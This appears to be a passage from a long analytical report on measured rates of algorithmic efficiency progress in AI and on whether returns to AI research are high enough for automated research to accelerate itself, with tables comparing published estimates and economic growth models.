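In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, and removed individual improvements to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer design itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate reductions would have predicted a factor of 21.7. The total for small models stayed below 100 even with published estimates for innovations they did not test.

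Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the remaining gain appears only in larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when they set a harder target, and they estimated it at 77-fold for the largest amounts of compute typical of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that switching to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain they could account for. That total works out to about 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months.

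The LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating five orders of magnitude to the 2023 level. A small error in how LSTMs scale would change the result considerably.

If gains do depend on scale, efficiency can appear to improve when nobody invents anything. Suppose that an old method reaches a loss proportional to 1/C^α with compute C, and a new method reaches 1/C^β, where β is larger than α. To match the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the new method's advantage is proportional to

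C^(β/α − 1)

This advantage grows as developers use more compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise notes that with a larger exponent, the efficiency multiplier rises with total compute.

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern transformers that all have the same design and are trained with exponentially rising compute. Their efficiency grows exponentially, by 63 percent a year, when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow at all when measured against a standard transformer.

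This can also make progress appear to accelerate. In the example, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and each tenfold increase raises the advantage over LSTMs by a factor of about 2.2. If compute doubled every 21 months, as it did before 2010, the advantage would double about every five years. If it doubled every 5.7 months, the later rate found by Sevilla and colleagues, the advantage would double about every 16 months. Measured efficiency would improve almost four times as fast after 2010, even though the algorithms had not changed. If growth in training compute slowed, efficiency gains would slow too.

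An extreme case appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models capability as

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers have more compute. Even if A became infinite on some date, capability would be only T². The same work offers a less restrictive interpretation of Gundlach's results: researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale precisely because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they might have found different ones.

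### Better data as well as better models

Patel and Han (2026) tested whether the gains come from algorithms at all in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The web pages in later collections were filtered much more carefully.

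Together, the 2025 text and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year (1.49 to 1.65), doubling it every 18 months. That compounds to a 15-fold gain over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, about three times as much. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the total in Gundlach's experiments.

Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to benefit from many recent changes, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from more text of mixed quality. They also excluded text written by AI. Their estimate is therefore probably low for leading models, but it comes from a controlled experiment, whereas the larger estimates come from comparing models that differed in many ways.

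### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean either frontier progress or catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much better algorithms would make the leading models without extra compute. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, but it can be much faster than frontier progress because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output. One example is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which preserved 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of that model's training compute.

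Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it requires a stronger model to copy from. A rapid fall in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't show that algorithms are advancing the frontier equally fast.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated frontier progress. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and related each model's capability to its training compute F:

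capability = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Llama models, which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods within each family. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability, the estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

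The range is so wide mainly because k is estimated from only 12 models. The original Llama family gives an estimate of fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. All three estimates describe the same history of leading models and differ only in the share of the improvement attributed to compute, so the higher figure for Llama 3.1, the newest family, is not evidence of acceleration.

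*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, measured catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025. Scher took a series of scores on a broad index of AI ability and tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each one. The median rate of progress was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold, so the compute needed halved about every three months by the first measure and every two by the second. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

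*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that progress was ninefold a year for models scoring at least 20 and 30,000-fold a year for those scoring at least 45. The series for the higher threshold starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less compute, about a week later, so the drop in compute between the two models does not reflect a year's worth of discoveries.

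One critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both took a lot of compute to train, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may do better on the index partly because developers train for its benchmarks, and many also use extra compute to reason before answering, which this method doesn't count. The critic still thought that catch-up progress was well above threefold a year. He forecast that the least compute needed to score 65 in September 2026 would be 13 times lower than a year earlier, not far from Scher's forecast of 20 times.

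In the 2026 review, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.92), based mainly on the compute needed to run a model. For a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, that compute fell 3.2-fold a year (a continuous rate of 1.17). The 2.5-fold estimate combines this result with three estimates for training.

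### Lining up the published rates

The table gives the main estimates in the same units. The ranges in brackets are not strictly comparable because each study uses its own definition of uncertainty.

| Study | What it measured | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5-fold (1.8–6.0) | 9 months |
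| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Early training of language models | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, from experiments | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading language models | 6-fold (1–50) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small language models | 1.57-fold (1.49–1.65) | 18 months |

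The apparent singularity in algorithmic efficiency, where the doubling time reaches zero, depends on which recent study the analyst selects. Plotted against publication dates, the doubling times of 16, 9, 8.4 and 4.6 months lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in early 2028. Replacing the last point with Gundlach's 11 months moves that date to late 2034. If Patel and Han's 18 months replaces it, doubling times get longer and the line never reaches zero.

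Other selections of estimates show no trend in the doubling time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three estimates with doubling times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that their similarity is misleading because they measure different things, such as the efficiency of training a model and of running it. The combined estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is equivalent to a doubling every 9 months, the same rate that Erdil and Besiroglu found for image recognition in 2022. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the past decade of efficiency gains as steady exponential growth.

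The figures do not rule out acceleration. The sixfold estimate covers recent models and includes some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study excluded, so part of the difference between the two estimates may be real. But the range of 1 to 50 includes every estimate from the earlier studies.

### How one large step changes the rate

An occasional breakthrough can also shorten doubling times for a while. Suppose that ordinary improvements raise efficiency by 50 percent a year, and that one new design adds a further 7.2-fold gain, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues for the transformer. Efficiency then doubles every 20.5 months over a five-year period without the new design, and every 10.4 months over a five-year period that includes it. A line through these two doubling times reaches zero about five years later. But the doubling time would return to 20.5 months over the next five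 years unless somebody found another improvement of the same size.

The size of the transformer step is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7 around the 7.2-fold estimate. Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer matched an older translation system with 61 times less compute, and Gundlach's estimate for 2017 was 77-fold. If the larger figures are right, a few steps like this could account for most of the measured progress, and a smooth curve would describe it poorly.

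### Tests within one dataset

Comparing earlier and later progress with the same data and method avoids most of these problems. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 by allowing the rate of progress to change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate of the doubling time was shorter after the change in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

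The 2017 result only weakly supports a hyperbola. Google researchers introduced the transformer in the middle of that year, so it falls in the later period and could have produced the difference on its own. Testing five dates also makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance. If progress had been speeding up continuously, splits at 2018, 2019 and 2020 should have shown it too, though the effect might have been too small to detect.

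In 2025, Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their capability scale. The best fit had a break in April 2024, after which the capability of leading models rose 1.95 times as fast as before, just below their twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. In simulated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

Capability depends on training compute as well as efficiency, so the break can't be attributed to algorithms alone. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the faster growth had added about 0.45 points on the capability scale. With k at 0.168, an efficiency gain equivalent to about 14 times as much training compute would explain that increase. The roughly tenfold saving from the reasoning methods of late 2024 could therefore explain most of the speed-up on its own. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which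 a measure based on training compute doesn't include.

In Scher's data, the median rate of catch-up was 16.1-fold a year for all models released since early 2023 and 16.6-fold for those released since July 2024. The median shows no acceleration, but the weighted average rose from 57-fold to 71-fold. This is a weak test because the two sets of models overlap heavily.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does not show a consistent rise in the rate of progress across scores either. For scores of 15 and 20, which GPT-4 had passed by March 2023, progress was 9- to 11-fold a year. For scores of 30 to 40, which models first reached around the start of 2025, it was 16- to 26-fold. For scores of 50 to 60, first reached in August 2025, it was 2- to 11-fold, though each of those estimates uses just two models released within two months of each other.

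Patel and Han's results are too erratic to show whether yearly gains are growing, even though they tested a model recipe and a text collection from every year. The Pile did much worse than the older text collection it followed, partly because it included patents and legal opinions that hardly help with the benchmarks. One newer model recipe also did worse than its predecessor at the largest scale.

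### What happened to older algorithms

Other fields of computing have longer records. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked at tasks including chess, Go and factoring large numbers. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years.

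In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied a wider range of algorithms, grouped into families by the problem they solve. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34 percent of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades. According to a summary by Ho and colleagues, between 30 and 43 percent of the families improved faster than hardware for problems with a million items, while many others barely improved.

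Linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources, shows that rapid algorithmic progress can slow down. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of successive versions of one program, which became over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Its speed doubled about every 8.4 months, the same as their estimate for language models. In another comparison, algorithms became only nine times faster between about 2001 and 2020, a doubling every six years. The slowdown may be smaller than it appears, because the two comparisons used different problems and newer programs can also solve many problems that the old ones could not.

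The effects of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate when both improve together, as they have in chess. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, leaving 12 percent for algorithms and everything else. But they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with a supercomputer. Better algorithms had evidently saved a great deal of computation, even though the statistical analysis attributed little of the variation to them. Running old and new methods on the same machine is a more reliable way to measure algorithmic progress.

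Sherry and Thompson suggest two reasons for the slowdown since the 1970s. Researchers may have found the easier improvements first, and some algorithms had already reached a theoretical limit. For example, an algorithm that sorts n items in random order by comparing pairs needs at least roughly n log n comparisons. Nobody has established a comparable limit for training an AI model to a given level of ability, so we cannot calculate how much more efficient training could become.

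## Whether AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough

AI companies have made their algorithms several times more efficient each year while hiring researchers and buying chips at a similar pace. For AI to speed up its own development, AI systems would have to supply the extra research. Economists judge whether that would be enough by the returns to research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The ranges of most published estimates of r for software include 1.

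### Why the threshold is 1

The derivation starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32 percent, because many of them try the same things or spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the researchers stay the same, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of gains that researchers could make only once: removing duplicated text from training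 data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

With a fixed human staff, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people can. The amount of AI labour depends on the hardware, C, and on how efficiently the systems run on it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when r = λ/β is above 1.

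Two published sets of values have almost the same λ but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48 for Stockfish, a free chess program, so r is 0.82. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses 0.4 and 0.32, so r is 1.25. In both cases, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which alone would speed up progress by a little under a third. But new ideas also get harder to find. With the Stockfish values, this more than cancels the speedup, and the growth rate falls by 6 percent. With the GATE values, the growth rate still rises by 6 percent.

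The table shows how much efficiency improves if growth starts at a rate that would double it in a year.

| Year | r = 0.82 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21-fold | 32-fold | 58-fold |
| 10 | 240-fold | 1,000-fold | 25,000-fold |
| 15 | 1,800-fold | 33,000-fold | 4.8 billion-fold |
| Date of infinity | none | none | year 18 |

After five years, the accelerating loop is ahead of the slowing one by a factor of less than three. If there were enough AI researchers for progress to start ten times faster, all these periods would be a tenth as long. The date at which the accelerating loop reaches infinity is calculated as if every improvement took effect at once, but a real loop would also have to satisfy the condition on generation times.

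Ord points out that in this equation, better efficiency lets a company run more copies of its AI researchers but doesn't make the copies any smarter. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more capable.

### Estimating r from other kinds of research

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the research input. If efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, the term A^(−β)L^λ must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L.

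Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a similar method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 percent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's calculation gives 0.32. They also found that agriculture, semiconductors and other industries needed more and more research to keep improving at a constant rate. If AI research had returns this low, it would slow down soon after its hardware stopped growing.

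Software seems to have higher returns. Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of test games its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. But a statistical model that allows for random jumps and unsteady growth gives 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15, so the result from simple division was almost three times too high and on the wrong side of the threshold.

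Data for other kinds of software are much poorer. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing papers. They started from a very broad assumption that gave r a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. A single observation narrowed this range considerably, but it can't show whether the equation itself is right.

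Others have estimated r specifically for AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a value of 1.2 in a 2025 study of how large such an explosion could be. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for computer vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares these figures with its own.

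| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | American productivity | 0.25 | 0.14–0.36 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.82 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
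| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for productivity and chess cover 95 percent and are calculated from standard errors, while the other four from Erdil and colleagues cover 90 percent.

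The highest estimate is one of the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues took a sentence from a study of logic solvers, which stated that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get a growth rate for the algorithms. The estimate for language models is more relevant, and its whole range is above 1, but it depends on the uncertain efficiency figures in the previous section.

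### Inputs that rise together

A long, smooth record can be uninformative. In the American data, the correlation between productivity and research effort is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The ratio r is easier to estimate than either exponent, provided that research effort really did drive productivity. The data provide only weak evidence that it did, since a test could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom measured it, had no effect (p = 0.13).

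This also means that an analyst could know r exactly and still not know the date to within a decade. With r at 1.25 and the starting growth rate used above, the equation reaches infinity in 18 years if λ is 0.4 and in 7 years if λ is 1.

The estimate of r also depends on how research input is defined. For a chess program, the input could be the people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster input growth lowers the estimate of r. Quick progress may also draw researchers into a field, so growth in input can be a result of progress as well as a cause.

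In AI, the most serious difficulty is that labour and computing power grew together. Staff numbers at leading companies have risen two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. An analyst who divides efficiency growth by staff growth alone credits researchers with all the gains that the extra chips made possible. The resulting estimate is too high for AI systems doing research on fixed hardware, which would add labour but no chips.

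If a 1 percent increase in labour has the same effect on research as a 1 percent increase in computing power, growing labour alone would produce only half of the measured returns, so r would have to be above 2 to produce acceleration. Of the central estimates in the table, only the one for logic solvers is that high.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyses this using the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ percent.

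If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing chips, and r has to be above 1, as in the ordinary condition. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share of the returns has to be above 1, as in the example of equal contributions. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as efficiency rose. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

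One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The increase was large enough to imply a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power were good substitutes.

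Improving the largest models may require experiments on a similar scale, in which case each useful experiment needs more computing power as models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu next measured research computing by the number of such experiments it could support. With their other assumptions unchanged, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

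The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ, but a change in it over time would. The assumption is an especially serious problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which suggests a very different split.

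People who doubt the bottleneck argue that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose the most promising ones, design them more carefully and test ideas on small models. If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of its largest one, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply that a constant saving doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from ever smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, more efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the largest models by the same factor.

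A ceiling may still allow a large, temporary speed-up, though not one that leads to a singularity. Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important in Whitfill and Wu's equation. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research effort. The limit rises to eightfold with σ at 0.75 and 512-fold with σ at 0.9. Duplicated effort reduces the benefit, so if λ is 0.4, a 512-fold increase in effort speeds up progress about twelvefold.

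The Stockfish estimate is weaker evidence for the feedback loop than its closeness to 1 suggests. It measures research input by the number of test games, which take computing power to run. The best-measured r in software therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a field gains researchers but no additional capacity for experiments.

Companies could estimate how strongly AI research feeds back on itself by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this experiment but notes that it would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

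### Research tasks that still need people

The derivation of the threshold assumes that AI can already do every part of research. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, drops that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that in the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students can always replace an outstanding researcher. Under that equation, enough copies of a mediocre AI system could likewise replace any expert.

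In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Progress can come from AI taking on more tasks, or from running more AI labour on the tasks it already does. If AI gets cheaper but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. If AI takes on new tasks but doesn't get cheaper, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work. Acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for efficiency and capability separately.

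Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 (continuous rates). For capability, he uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, and assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow a particular distribution. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46 percent of horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to better algorithms, and estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

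Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, AI took on new tasks fast enough but did not get cheaper fast enough. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

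A central estimate of 1.07 leaves very little margin. If research input includes both chips and staff, weighted equally, it grows by about 1.03 a year and the returns to efficiency fall to 0.90. Tadepalli says his model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. He also calculates r by simple division, which worked so poorly for Stockfish.

### A test based on productivity in 2026

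Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and eight colleagues approached the question more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They traced one trip around the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

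(returns to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. From the relation between scores and training compute, they estimated the last term at 6.5. Gaining one point on the index therefore requires roughly 15 percent more efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if that point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

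The productivity evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. This is well below the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

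Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Gains in engineers' productivity also overstate the increase in research effort, because research depends on computing power as well as labour.

The result depends just as much on the returns to research. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, while research inputs triple, the returns are 2.1. The table shows the strength of the loop for different combinations. Values above 1 mean the acceleration sustains itself.

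| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Returns of 1 | Returns of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination crosses the threshold. The case against a self-sustaining loop over this period is therefore fairly good, though not conclusive.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, the loop's current strength would be 1.1 even with returns of 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit of each point to grow, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening, and they do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

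OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the models valuable, and it means that research input may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. Unless efficiency growth has sped up as well, the returns to research are lower than 1.

### Adding the money that AI earns

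Hardware does not stay fixed for long if AI brings in money to buy more of it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek work out when several feedback loops that strengthen one another produce explosive growth. Two loops can accelerate together even if neither is strong enough to do so alone.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies their result to AI companies, which can spend revenue on training compute, data and experiments. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, these financial loops have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If training compute were the only financial loop, each one-point gain on the capability index would have to raise spending on training compute by about 7 percent.

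Part of the growth in AI revenue comes from more customers adopting products that were already available. Construction times slow the financial loops, and some projects never get built. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What AI companies measure

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. The best model of April 2026 made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

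More code need not mean proportionally more progress, since AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but Anthropic ran it on its own model. Other tests give mixed results. Leading models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

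Anthropic also has an index of how far it has automated its research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the index divides model development into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates AI's share of the work in it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

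The share of work that AI leads is a different measure from the speed of research, so its steep rise does not establish that a feedback loop is taking off. Suppose a project consists of tasks that people do one after another. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish in 74 percent of the time, so research would be only 35 percent faster. AI can speed up research further by helping with the work that people lead. The index does not measure that help or whether the automated work produces better algorithms.

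In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware would still slow down even if such a system replaced every human researcher. When METR asked about acceleration itself in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median professional-level forecaster gave 8 percent.

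### Speed-ups that run out

AI is likely to help with some parts of model development much more than others. It does best on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making an existing program run faster. A new kind of model is harder to check, because a company may have to train it to find out whether the design works.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how AI that helps with only some parts of training can produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only from 100 to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. Making the same process another 100 times cheaper would then save less than 1 percent of the original cost.

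While easy improvements last, efficiency can grow faster each month, and a hyperbola may fit the data well. This acceleration ends when a process that AI has not been improving accounts for nearly all the resources used, unless AI has by then learned to improve it too. Some processes also have a known limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

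Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in software, mathematics and games, where AI can check its own results, than in work generally. The research loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so other abilities could fall behind, particularly those that require data AI systems can't generate themselves.

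## The length of tasks AI can do, and the AI 2027 curve

Faster growth in training compute or algorithmic efficiency matters because it makes AI systems more capable, and a measure of ability captures the effect of both. Ability can also accelerate when neither of them does, if each gain needs less effective compute than the one before. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied partly on a curve with this kind of acceleration. On that curve, the length of task that AI can complete becomes infinite at the end of 2028.

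### How METR measures a time horizon

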